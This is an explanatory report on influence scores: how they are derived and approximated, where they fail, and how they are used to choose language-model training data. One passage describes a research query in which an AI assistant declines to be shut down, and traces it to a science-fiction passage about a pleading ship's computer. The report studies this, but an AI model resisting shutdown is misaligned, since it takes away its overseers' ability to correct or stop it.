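# Choosing training data with influence scores before a model is trained

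## What an influence score measures

An influence score estimates how much one training example changes what a machine-learning model does. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points that a fitted model depends on most. Machine-learning researchers applied it to neural networks in 2017 to explain the outputs of trained models, and since about 2023 they have also used the scores to choose which data to train a model on. Influence scores are one family of tools for data attribution, which means tracing a trained model's behaviour back to the examples that shaped it.

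### Training, and the question of a missing example

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets these numbers by example. A loss function assigns each example a number, which is large when the model's output is far from the right one. For a language model the examples are texts, cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and the loss on a text is low when the model gave high probability to each token that actually came next. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, moves on to the next batch of examples, and repeats this many thousands of times. If θ stands for the parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, and η for the size of the step (the learning rate), one step on z is

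θ_new = θ − η ∇L(z, θ)

Developers usually train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller dataset chosen to teach something specific, such as following instructions.

An influence score estimates how the finished model would differ if one example had been missing from its training data. The sure way to measure this difference is to train again from the start without the example and compare the two models on a query, which can be a single example of interest or a reference set of examples on which the developer wants low loss. Doing this for every document in a corpus of a million would take a million extra training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to estimate all of these differences from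 a single trained model.

### The influence function

The derivation treats removing a training example as changing its weight. Let θ* be the parameters that minimise the average loss over n training examples, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Adding a small weight ε to one example z changes the objective to R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Setting ε = −1/n is equivalent to removing z from the training set, and setting ε = 1/n is equivalent to adding another copy of it. The minimum moves from θ* to θ* + Δ, and the task is to find Δ when ε is small.

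At the new minimum the slope is zero:

∇R(θ* + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0

Close to θ*, the first term is roughly ∇R(θ*) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which records how fast each slope changes as each parameter moves. Since θ* was already a minimum, ∇R(θ*) is zero. In the second term Δ makes only a tiny difference, because ε multiplies it, so ∇L(z, θ*) will do. What remains is HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ*) ≈ 0, and therefore

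Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The loss on a query q changes by its own slope times Δ. Setting ε = −1/n for a removal gives

change in query loss on removing z ≈ S(z, q) / n, where S(z, q) = ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

S(z, q) is the influence score. A positive score means the example is helpful, because removing it raises the loss on the query and adding another copy lowers it. A negative score means the example is harmful. All later scores use this sign convention. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because it describes the effect of adding weight. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) drops the minus sign, as this report does. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) points out that, to this order of approximation, adding and removing an example have equal and opposite effects. A formula built for deletions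 can therefore also score additions.

The query gradient identifies the parameter changes that matter for the query. The training gradient is the pull that z exerts on the parameters. It tends to be strong for examples that the model fits badly, so outliers and wrongly labelled examples tend to get large scores. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much a parameter change would raise the loss on the other training examples. Where it would hardly raise that loss, a small pull can move the parameters a long way. Koh and Liang left this factor out when scoring training images for a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image with the same label as the test image then looked helpful, and every image with the other label looked harmful. With the full formula, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image.

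### A worked example with three points

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, which estimates the mean of some numbers. The training points are 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on a point z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)². Training gives θ* = 3. The query is 2, so its loss is ½(3 − 2)² = 0.5. At θ*, the gradient on any point z is 3 − z, so the query gradient is 1, and the Hessian is also 1. The score of each point is therefore 3 − z, and dividing it by n = 3 gives the predicted change in query loss.

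| Point removed | Score | Predicted change in query loss | Mean after retraining | Actual change in query loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +0.67 | 4 | +1.5 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.33 | 3.5 | +0.625 |
| 6 | −3 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.375 |

The formula ranks the points correctly, with 1 the most helpful, 2 next, and 6 harmful, but it gets the sizes of their effects wrong. Part of the error comes from the Hessian, which still includes all three points although only two remain after a removal. The formula therefore moves the mean only two-thirds as far as retraining does, for example 0.67 instead of 1 when point 1 is removed. The rest of the error comes from treating the query loss as a straight line when it is a curve with its minimum at 2. This affects point 6 most. The formula predicts that removing it will lower the loss by 1, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.5 and cannot be negative.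 Retraining without point 6 moves the mean past 2 to 1.5, and the loss starts to rise again once the mean passes 2.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, describe a similar general pattern: influence functions capture the character of the change but often underestimate its size, especially in models with many parameters. A Newton step, which recomputes the Hessian without the removed examples, is more accurate, and for a quadratic loss like this one it gives exactly the retrained parameters. But it requires a new inverse for each removal, so few people use it at scale. The influence function can be accurate enough when the model is simple and there are many data points. Koh and Liang trained a linear classifier on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, removed each of the 500 most influential images in turn, and found that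 the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

### Cheaper estimators and what they drop

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by using an iterative method to solve for the product of H⁻¹ and the query gradient. They then need only one dot product per training example. This is still slow for language models because the solver may take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Later estimators make trade-offs to reduce the computation further.

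**Gradient similarity.** The simplest saving is to leave the Hessian out. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, arrived at this by following the training run itself. Their method, TracIn, starts from a single step of gradient descent. A step on z moves the parameters by −η ∇L(z, θ), so the loss on the query falls by about

η ∇L(q, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

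If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z helps with q. Adding up these amounts over all the steps that used z gives z's share of the total fall in query loss. In the ideal version, which measures the query loss before and after every step, the shares of all examples sum exactly to that total. This version also trains on one example per step, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, calls unrealistic because training would be far too slow. To reduce computation, TracIn in practice sums the dot products at a few saved checkpoints, which may make it less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

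TracIn needs no converged model, and it can score an example that was never in the training set. However, it ignores how the rest of the training data limits the effect of adding or removing an example. If an example has an exact duplicate, removing one copy changes almost nothing because the other remains, yet TracIn credits both. Garima and colleagues consider this a strength because the copies together shaped the model, but a developer deciding whether to pay for the second copy may disagree. In the three-point example, TracIn's dot product at the final mean gives the same ranking as the full formula, but only because the model has one parameter, so the Hessian just rescales the scores. Long gradients can also dominate the dot product, so many researchers first scale every gradient to the same length. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) does this to favour alignment over size.

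*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses random projection to shrink the influence calculation while keeping a form of curvature. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained parameters, which turns the task into logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) with gradients as inputs. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces its length from millions or billions of numbers to far fewer and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. It then applies a known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, with a small matrix in place of the Hessian. Finally, it averages over several models trained on random parts of the data and sets weak scores to zero.

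Park and colleagues tested TRAK by training models on random halves of the data and checking whether the summed scores of each half predicted how the models' outputs ranked. TRAK did about as well as datamodels, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. A datamodel is a function that predicts a trained model's loss or other output from which examples were in its training set, and fitting one directly can take tens of thousands of training runs. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, prove that TRAK's linear approximation and projection can both cause large errors, mainly for models with fewer parameters than training examples. These errors may make the exact ranking wrong, although strongly influential examples stay well apart from weak ones.

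**Kronecker-factored curvature.** Grosse and colleagues kept more of the Hessian and applied their method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their estimator, EK-FAC, treats each layer as a separate block of the matrix, ignoring interactions between layers. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs are independent of the gradients at the output, which lets the block factor into two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the output gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, and so 4 million weights, the full block has 16 trillion entries, while the two factors have 1 million and 16 million. The "E" stands for a correction that keeps the factors' principal directions but re-estimates how strongly the gradients vary along each.

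Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and applied EK-FAC only to the weights of the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) tested such approximations one at a time and found that splitting the blocks into factors harmed attribution most. The eigenvalue correction reduced this harm but did not remove it. Better curvature approximations generally gave better scores, and in a controlled test on small language models, Sindlinger and colleagues likewise found that plain gradient similarity was the weakest of three estimators. Whichever curvature approximation is used, scoring every document in a pretraining corpus also requires computing a gradient for each one, which takes as much compute as pretraining itself.

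### What the scores were for

The original purpose of influence scores was to explain a model's outputs. Koh and Liang built a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, and deliberately skewed its training data by leaving in only four children, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the scores of the four children were 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest score. Inspecting the model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child.

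Grosse and colleagues asked the same kind of question about language models. One of their queries was a dialogue in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

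Influence scores can reveal mislabelled data when each example is scored for its influence on itself. A model can learn a wrong label only from the example that carries it, so that example's self-influence is high. Garima and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of a set of small photographs and ranked all the images by self-influence. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking held more than 80% of the relabelled images. The first fifth of the ranking from influence functions, which they computed on the last layer only, held less than half.

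Researchers have also used the scores to find the training text from which a model learned a fact, such as a country's capital. The results here are more mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which ordinary keyword search was better than influence scores at finding texts that state the fact. A text can make the right answer more likely without stating it, for instance by mentioning the capital often, so poor results on this task do not by themselves prove that the scores are wrong.

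### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation assumed that training had converged, so that the average training loss has zero slope at θ*. It also assumed that the loss curves upward in every direction, so that the Hessian H has an inverse and training has a single minimum. A logistic regression with a mild penalty on large parameters meets both conditions, but large neural networks generally meet neither. Developers stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting, many different parameter settings fit the data about equally well, and the loss surface can be flat or even curve downward in places. The usual fix is to replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a related matrix that has no negative curvature, and to add a small constant along its diagonal, which is known as damping. These changes make the calculation possible, but the resulting score no longer measures what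 the original derivation defined.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested how well influence scores predict the effect of removing a training example and retraining from scratch. They removed random single examples from the training data of five small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in test loss was close to zero, ranging from −0.08 to 0.12. The scores were much better at predicting how the finished model would change if it gave less weight to an example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.99. Koh and Liang had earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 for a small network that had not converged. But they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting over,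 and they checked only the 100 most influential examples, whose effects are probably the easiest to distinguish from noise.

Training noise is a separate difficulty, because two runs on identical data produce different models when their random starting points and order of examples differ. Retraining without an example therefore has no single result. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead study how the whole range of models that training might produce shifts when the data change. They find that influence functions are a limiting case of the answer, even if the loss doesn't curve upward everywhere. This justifies the formula for deep learning better than its original derivation did, but the result describes many possible training runs, and a developer ends up with only one of them.

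## What changes when the score must guide training that has not happened

To explain an output, a researcher looks for the training examples with the highest scores. Everything the formula needs already exists, because the researcher starts with a finished model, its training data and the output.

A developer selecting data before training lacks most of what an influence score normally requires. The model has no final parameters yet at which to compute gradients. There is also no single output whose influences the developer wants to measure, because the new model should be good at many things, including some that nobody has thought to test. The candidate pool is usually much larger than the training set, so most of the scoring effort goes into documents that the developer will discard.

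### The selection pipeline

Selection methods differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. Collect a candidate pool. Input: raw text. Output: documents to score, often after a cheap filter has thinned them out.
2. Choose a reference set. Input: the abilities that the new model should have. Output: examples on which lower loss will count as success.
3. Obtain a scoring model. Input: some training data, such as a random sample of the pool. Output: parameters at which to compute gradients.
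4. Score the candidates. Input: the pool, the reference set and the scoring model. Output: one number per document.
5. Build the training set. Input: the scores and a budget of tokens. Output: a list of documents, or a weight for each one.
6. Train the model. Input: the chosen documents. Output: a model that the developer can compare with one trained on random documents from the same pool.

The scoring model can be a small proxy for a larger model, or an early checkpoint of the model in training. The developer can score the pool once, as DsDm (2024) does with small models. The developer can also return to step 3 during training, either in stages, as in MATES (2024), or at every training step.

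The reference set has to represent everything the developer cares about. Averaging the gradients of its examples keeps the compute needed for scoring low, but it hides conflicts. A document that helps with mathematics and harms dialogue by the same amount gets a score of zero, just like a document that has no effect.

### Removing, reweighting and replacing

A score also depends on the change to the data whose effect it is meant to predict. The position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three such changes, drawing on the analysis by Bae and colleagues. Let f be some measure of the trained model, such as its loss on the reference set.

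- Removing an example z changes f by f(θ₋z) − f(θ), where θ₋z are the parameters after training without z. The comparison is over many possible runs.
- Reweighting z changes f at the rate ∂f(θ_ε)/∂ε at ε = 0, where z has weight 1 + ε in training.
- Replacing one data mixture w with another, w′, changes f by f(θ_w′) − f(θ_w).

Reweighting, removing and replacing a point can have quite different effects. In the three-point example, extending the reweighting rate for the point 6 to full removal predicts that the query loss will fall by 1, but removing the point lowers the loss by only 0.375. Replacing the point with a second copy of 2 lowers the loss by 0.444, and replacing it with a second copy of 1 lowers the loss by only 0.278.

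Influence functions estimate the reweighting rate, but under a fixed token budget, each document selected takes the place of another. When one document replaces another in a large corpus, the difference between their scores may be a good enough guide. But selection often discards most of the pool, and a linear estimate is least reliable for large changes. When Bae and colleagues removed larger and larger shares of a small digit classifier's training data, the error from this approximation rose sharply, as did the gap between retraining from scratch and continuing from the existing parameters.

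### Why past contribution is not future value

Even a perfect account of what each document did for an earlier model would not settle what to train on next. Matlin and colleagues define the quantity that a developer needs as conditional data value:

Δ_f(a | θ_t, w, B_t)

The value of a data change a, such as adding a million documents about chemistry, is the change in f it causes, given the current checkpoint θ_t, the data mixture w and the remaining training budget B_t. The same documents can therefore have a high value at one point in training and none at another.

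In the one-parameter model, whether a training example helps or harms depends on the checkpoint. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the reference point is 2, and the developer is considering a training step on the point 1. If θ is currently 5, the step moves it to 4.6 and lowers the reference loss from 4.5 to 3.38. If θ has already passed 2 and is now 1.5, the step moves it further away, to 1.45, and the loss rises from 0.125 to 0.151.

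Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, found a similar reversal in a small network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network learns broad distinctions before fine ones. Training on "dog" helps it with "sparrow" while it is learning to tell animals from plants, but makes it worse at "sparrow" later, when it is learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining the network without "dog" gave a similar pattern over time. Influence also changed sign in Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints from throughout training. Very early on, training on opening delimiters, such as brackets, helped the model with closing ones and vice versa, but this effect soon reversed.

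These reversals are a problem for methods that add up influence over a whole run, as TracIn does. An example that helped early and harmed later can have a total near zero, although it mattered at both times.

Other data becomes useful only when the model is ready to learn from it. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model and gave extra weight to text with repeated patterns, which teaches models to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. The extra weight sped up learning much more when they applied it just as this ability was starting to form than when they applied it earlier.

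The best choice of data can also depend on how much training remains. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on solutions to mathematics problems written by two larger models. For each problem they kept either the most or the least probable solution, as measured by the smaller model. After one pass through the data, the probable solutions gave better results on at least eight of ten tests at every model size. After five passes, the improbable solutions gave better results on nine tests for the 8-billion-parameter model and six for the 7-billion-parameter one, but the two smallest models still did better with the probable solutions. The study selected data by probability, not influence, but an influence score computed early in training may likewise favour data that is best only for a short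 run.

### How later training wears away an example's effect

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, work out what happens to the effect of an example after the model has trained on it. They consider removing z from one particular step, s, and leaving the rest of the run as it was. If training ends at step T, the loss on a query q changes by approximately

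η_s ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1})] ∇L(z, θ_s)

The rightmost term is the push that z gave the parameters at step s, and the leftmost term is the query gradient at the end of training. Each later step k adds one factor between them, where I is the identity matrix and H_k is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. Each factor typically shrinks the push in directions where the later batch's loss curves upward and leaves it unchanged in others. In the one-parameter model the Hessian is 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each later step keeps 90% of the push, and about 12% remains after 20 more steps.

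How much of an example's effect lasts therefore depends on what comes after it. An early document about quantum computing loses most of its effect if many others on the subject follow, but keeps more of it if few do. The ordinary influence function misses this because it gives identical examples the same score wherever they appeared in training. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) reached the related conclusion that influence fades over training time, even when training involves no randomness, which limits how well influence functions can predict the result of a long run.

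Wang and colleagues also used their estimator to study when during training selection helps. They trained a Pythia model with 410 million parameters on 1% of the Pile, a large public text collection. Average influence on the final model was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then gradually rose again. They then trained models on batches chosen for how closely their gradients matched those of a validation set. Choosing batches this way only in the two high-influence periods, which together made up less than half of the run, worked about as well as doing so throughout. Doing so only in the first period, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the gain.

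Scoring only during these periods could save much of the computation needed to score at every step. But Wang and colleagues identified the periods by analysing a completed run, and a developer would need to know them in advance. The evidence also comes from one small model and a small part of one corpus, so the periods may fall elsewhere in a larger run.

### Early attempts with language models

*Farewell to Aimless Large-scale Pretraining* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first attempts to select pretraining data by influence. Its method, Influential Subset Selection, trained for one task at a time, which avoided the problem of representing many abilities. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested it on eight text-classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic and film reviews by sentiment.

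For each task, one method first trains a scoring model on the task's own training data, without any large-scale pretraining. A keyword search then narrows the pretraining corpus to texts that resemble the task. The method scores these texts by the dot product of two gradients, one on the text and one on labelled validation examples from the task. To save time, it uses only the last layer's gradients and scores texts in small batches. It then trains a new model on the highest-scoring texts together with the task data.

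At the largest of three scales, the selected text came to 0.72 GB per task, or 0.45% of the 160 GB used to train RoBERTa-large, a standard language model at the time. Training took 0.19% as much computation. The resulting models averaged 85.36 out of 100 on F1, an accuracy measure, across the eight tasks, compared with 85.50 for RoBERTa-large, which has about three times as many parameters. Of the two RoBERTa models, the method outperformed only the smaller RoBERTa-base, which averaged 84.12, although the paper's abstract describes it as outperforming RoBERTa.

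Influence scores account for only part of this reduction in data. An earlier method called TLM, which selects text by keyword search alone, averaged 85.31 with 3.64 GB per task. Keyword search therefore accounts for the reduction from 160 GB to 3.64 GB, and influence scores reduced the data by a further factor of five. When both methods used 0.72 GB, influence selection scored 0.65 points higher. However, each task needs its own model, and labelled examples of the task must be available before training begins. Training eight such models takes only about 1.5% of the computation used to train RoBERTa-large, but none of them is a general-purpose model.

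In *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023), Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted a general multilingual model and used no reference set. They relied on self-influence, the dot product of an example's gradient with itself, which measures how strongly the example changes the parameters, whether or not the change is useful. As with mislabelled photographs, a high value can be a sign of bad data. When they scrambled the word order of texts in English, Hindi and Bengali, the average self-influence rose substantially.

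Their first method filters the data before training. They trained an mT5-base model on random web text for 200,000 steps, used it to score a larger pool, discarded the documents with the highest self-influence, and trained a new model of the same size on the rest. After fine-tuning on English data only, the new model did better than the original on all five multilingual benchmarks, for example scoring 71.2% against 70.0% on a test of logical inference between sentences. Discarding the documents with the lowest self-influence instead gave worse results than random data. But the method requires two pretraining runs, one just to produce the scores.

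The second method, PRESENCE, needs only one run. It splits each training batch into small groups of examples, computes a self-influence score sᵢ for each group, and weights that group's gradient by

wᵢ = exp(τsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

A positive τ favours groups with high self-influence, and a negative τ favours groups with low self-influence. Thakkar and colleagues set τ to 1 for the first 100,000 of one million steps, then switched it to −1. They reasoned that a large gradient early in training usually means the model has something new to learn, while later it is more often a sign of noise. The schedule accounts only crudely for changes in which data is most useful, because it switches once, at a step the researchers chose by hand.

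PRESENCE improved mT5-base on all five benchmarks, by 0.1 to 3.9 points after fine-tuning on English data. mT5-large gained up to 19 points, but its baseline was unusually weak. Without reweighting, it scored 64.2 on one question-answering test, while the smaller mT5-base scored 72.9. Much of the gain may therefore come from fixing a training run that had gone badly. PRESENCE also increased training time by 30%.

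Thakkar and colleagues used shorter runs of 200,000 steps to test whether the order of the two stages matters. On the inference test, the original order scored 70.1%, the reverse order 67.6% and ordinary training 70.0%. On one question-answering test, the original order scored 2.6 points lower than ordinary training. The evidence that this schedule helps is therefore fairly weak, although reversing it seems to hurt performance.

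### Measuring influence without a reference set

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, also do without a reference set, but they measure whether an example pulls the model in a particular direction. Their target is the end of the training run itself. If θ_T are the final parameters and Δ_t is the update at step t, the influence of that step's batch is the amount by which it reduces the squared distance to θ_T:

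‖θ_T − θ_t‖² − ‖θ_T − θ_{t+1}‖² = 2Δ_t · (θ_T − θ_t) − ‖Δ_t‖²

The first term on the right is large when the update points towards the final parameters, and the second subtracts the squared length of the update. A batch has negative influence if its update moves the model further from the final parameters. Nishida and colleagues divide a batch's influence among its examples and estimate it from saved checkpoints.

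The study applied the measure to 18 Pythia training runs, each with 154 checkpoints. The models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and some runs differed only in their starting parameters or the order of their data. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, average influence peaked about 40,000 steps into a run of 143,000. At most about 1% of examples had negative influence during roughly the first 70,000 steps, but the share was 8 to 10% near the end.

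The kinds of text with the most influence also changed during training. Early on, science and computing texts were common among the examples with the lowest influence, while literature ranked relatively higher. Later, science and computing became more common among the examples with the highest influence, and literature among those with the lowest. This shift was broadly consistent across runs, except for one already known to have trained badly. Difficult texts, meaning those to which a large, fully trained model assigned low probability, had their greatest relative influence in the middle of training. This does not fit the common idea that training should progress from easy to hard examples.

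To check the estimates made from checkpoints, Nishida and colleagues retrained parts of the smallest model's run and saved every step. The correlation between estimated and exact influence was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late, so the early results are the least certain. The calculation also assumes plain gradient descent, but the Pythia models were trained with a more complicated optimiser that carries over information from earlier batches.

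The pattern depends on the choice of target. When Nishida and colleagues instead scored examples with a TracIn-style method, using reference sets from four subject areas, the shift from literature to science did not consistently appear. Early in training, the highest-scoring examples came disproportionately from the subject the reference set covered. Using the final parameters is also a choice of target. Replacing them with the parameters from step 140,000 hardly changed the rankings, but using much earlier checkpoints changed them substantially.

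The main obstacle to using influence scores for selection is that the final parameters don't exist until training ends. A developer could use the parameters from an earlier run, but would then favour data that leads to the same model again, including any faults it learned from its training data. A more practical use may be planning the data mixture for each stage of training. Some recent pretraining recipes already increase the share of mathematics and code in later stages. Nishida and colleagues see their results as support for this practice, but they did not train any models to test it.

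## Scoring the whole corpus once with small models

A developer with no finished model to take gradients from can train a few small models on random data, use them to score every candidate once, and train the large model on the best-scoring text. In *DSDM*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) did this with a web corpus of more than 200 billion tokens. They reported that their method, dataset selection with datamodels (DsDm), helped as much as doubling the training computation. A later comparison found almost no gain. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks each group selected for and tested on.

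### Selection as an optimisation problem

Developers often filter web text by how good it looks to a person, for example by its resemblance to Wikipedia. Engstrom and colleagues start instead from the result they want. Let L(S) be the expected loss on the reference set after training on a set S. The best training set of k examples from the candidate pool is

S* = the set S with |S| = k that minimises L(S)

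Finding S* by trial would take a training run for every possible S, so they replace L(S) with a prediction from datamodels. They describe a training set by a vector x with one entry per candidate, which is 1 if the set includes the candidate and 0 if it doesn't. For a reference example q, a linear datamodel predicts

loss on q ≈ c_q · x

where c_q holds one coefficient per candidate. Each coefficient is the amount that including the candidate adds to the loss, whatever else is in the set. A helpful candidate lowers the loss and has a negative coefficient, so the coefficient is an influence score with its sign reversed.

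The average prediction over n reference examples is c̄ · x, where c̄ = (1/n) Σ c_q. This is the sum of the chosen candidates' entries in c̄. The set of size k with the lowest predicted loss therefore contains the k candidates with the smallest entries, which can be found by sorting instead of searching over all subsets.

A linear datamodel can be accurate for one kind of training set and misleading for another, such as a set of only top-scoring candidates. In the three-point example from earlier, with training points 1, 2 and 6 and a query of 2, training on the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 6} and {2, 6} gives query losses of 0.125, 1.125 and 2. Coefficients of −0.375 for point 1, 0.5 for point 2 and 1.5 for point 6 reproduce all three losses exactly, and the two smallest coefficients identify the best pair. But for training sets of size one, the same coefficients rank point 1 best, with an impossible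 predicted loss of −0.375. The best single point is actually 2, which gives a loss of zero, compared with 0.5 for point 1.

### Adapting TRAK to a web corpus

Engstrom and colleagues estimate the coefficients with TRAK, because fitting them directly would take too many training runs. TRAK was designed for classifiers, which make one prediction per example, whereas a language model makes one for every token. They therefore apply it to the sum

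f = Σ log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ))

where pⱼ is the probability the model gives to the correct token at position j. A higher f means better predictions, so the candidates that raise f most are the ones with the smallest loss coefficients. TRAK also gives more weight to training examples that the model predicts badly. For text, this weight becomes one minus the average probability of the correct token.

The procedure has four steps:

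1. Cut C4, a public collection of English web pages, into slices of 1,024 tokens. This gives about 217 million candidates. A slice can contain the end of one page and the start of the next.
2. Train four models with 125 million parameters each, on about 82 million slices (38% of the pool) per model.
3. Compute each model's gradient on every slice in the pool and project it down to 16,384 numbers.
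4. Do the same for about 30,000 reference examples, average the terms of TRAK's formula over the four models, and combine them into scores.

The projection shrinks the matrix that TRAK has to invert from about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ entries to 268 million.

Engstrom and colleagues measure compute in passes, each of which runs a small model forward and backward on one slice. The total is 1.2 billion passes. Training the four models takes 328 million, and computing gradients for the pool takes 868 million, or about 73% of the total. The reference examples add almost nothing. The researchers did not try to reduce the compute, for example by testing whether fewer than four models would be enough.

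### Selecting for one task

Engstrom and colleagues first tested whether DsDm improves performance on the task it selects for. They used four tasks:

- SQuAD: answering questions about Wikipedia passages.
- Jeopardy: trivia questions from the television quiz.
- LAMBADA: predicting the last word of a passage from a book.
- CS-Algorithms: small problems such as checking whether brackets match.

They split each task's examples into a reference set and a test set. They searched C4 for test examples whose text and answer both appeared in a single slice, and removed the six they found, all from LAMBADA. For each task, they trained 125-million-parameter models on different fractions of the pool. Every model trained on the same total number of tokens, so models with smaller selections saw the same text more often. This total is 6 billion tokens in the main text but 26 billion in the paper's table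 of training settings, and the larger figure also fits the paper's compute comparisons.

DsDm improved performance on all four tasks. Its models matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random data with ten times the compute. The ranking was informative at both ends, since performance fell as the selection grew to include lower-ranked slices, and training on the lowest-ranked slices gave much worse results than training on random ones.

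Two methods that select text by its similarity to the task did much worse. One was a classifier like the one used to filter GPT-3's training data. The other, DSIR, samples text so that short word sequences appear about as often as they do in the target examples. Neither consistently beat random selection on tasks such as SQuAD and CS-Algorithms. They matched DsDm only on LAMBADA, the only one of the four tasks whose examples contain no instructions. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that word sequences may not capture how instructions define a task.

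The text DsDm ranks highest can look surprisingly poor. For SQuAD, its top 0.01% of slices included an advertisement for leather sofas with a question for the reader, a page of repetitive sentences about the word "adventurer", and an advertisement for answers to an IBM certification exam. DSIR's selections looked much more like SQuAD, with passages on the Greek Old Testament and the wartime Soviet government. For Jeopardy and CS-Algorithms, many of DsDm's top slices looked like nonsense.

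Some of the slices that DsDm ranked lowest for SQuAD also contained questions and answers, such as an interview transcript broken up by timestamps. Engstrom and colleagues compare these to mislabelled examples and suggest that leaving them out may explain part of the gain, but they did not test this separately. A later paper, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), reports better models from ranking individual documents by how well they match benchmark examples, which suggests that similarity can be useful. The two similarity methods may therefore have failed because of how they measure similarity.

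### What the twofold multiplier rests on

In the second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues looked for gains on tasks they had not selected for. Their reference set was an equal mix of LAMBADA, SQuAD and Jeopardy, and they tested on 15 other benchmarks. They trained models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using about 20 training tokens per parameter. All influence scores came from the 125-million-parameter models.

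At 1.3 billion parameters, the 15 accuracies add up to 575.0 with DsDm and 545.2 with random data. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on random data with twice the compute reaches 574.0, almost the same total as DsDm, and this is the basis for the twofold compute multiplier. The averages in the last row of this table are these totals divided by 15.

| Average accuracy, % | Random data, 1.3B | DsDm, 1.3B | Random data, 1.8B, twice the compute |
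|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.8 | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| Language understanding | 61.2 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 27.1 | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| Symbolic problem solving | 9.0 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| World knowledge | 29.7 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| All 15 benchmarks | 36.3 | 38.3 | 38.3 |

The whole gain came from the three reading comprehension and three world knowledge benchmarks, while the combined score on the other nine fell slightly. CoQA and NewsQA, which test reading comprehension, and a set of factual questions based on Wikidata account for three-quarters of the total gain. The score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, fell from 44.9% to 42.3%, while doubling the compute raised it to 50.1%. DsDm improved reading comprehension more than doubling the compute did, improved world knowledge slightly less than doubling did, and did not improve commonsense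 reasoning or language understanding.

The gains appear on benchmarks that resemble the reference set, which includes SQuAD for reading comprehension and Jeopardy for world knowledge. Engstrom and colleagues confirmed this by selecting data for each task separately and training 760-million-parameter models on it. Selecting for one task generally improved results on related benchmarks, but selecting for LAMBADA alone led to lower world knowledge scores than random selection. Selecting for all three tasks together gave the best average.

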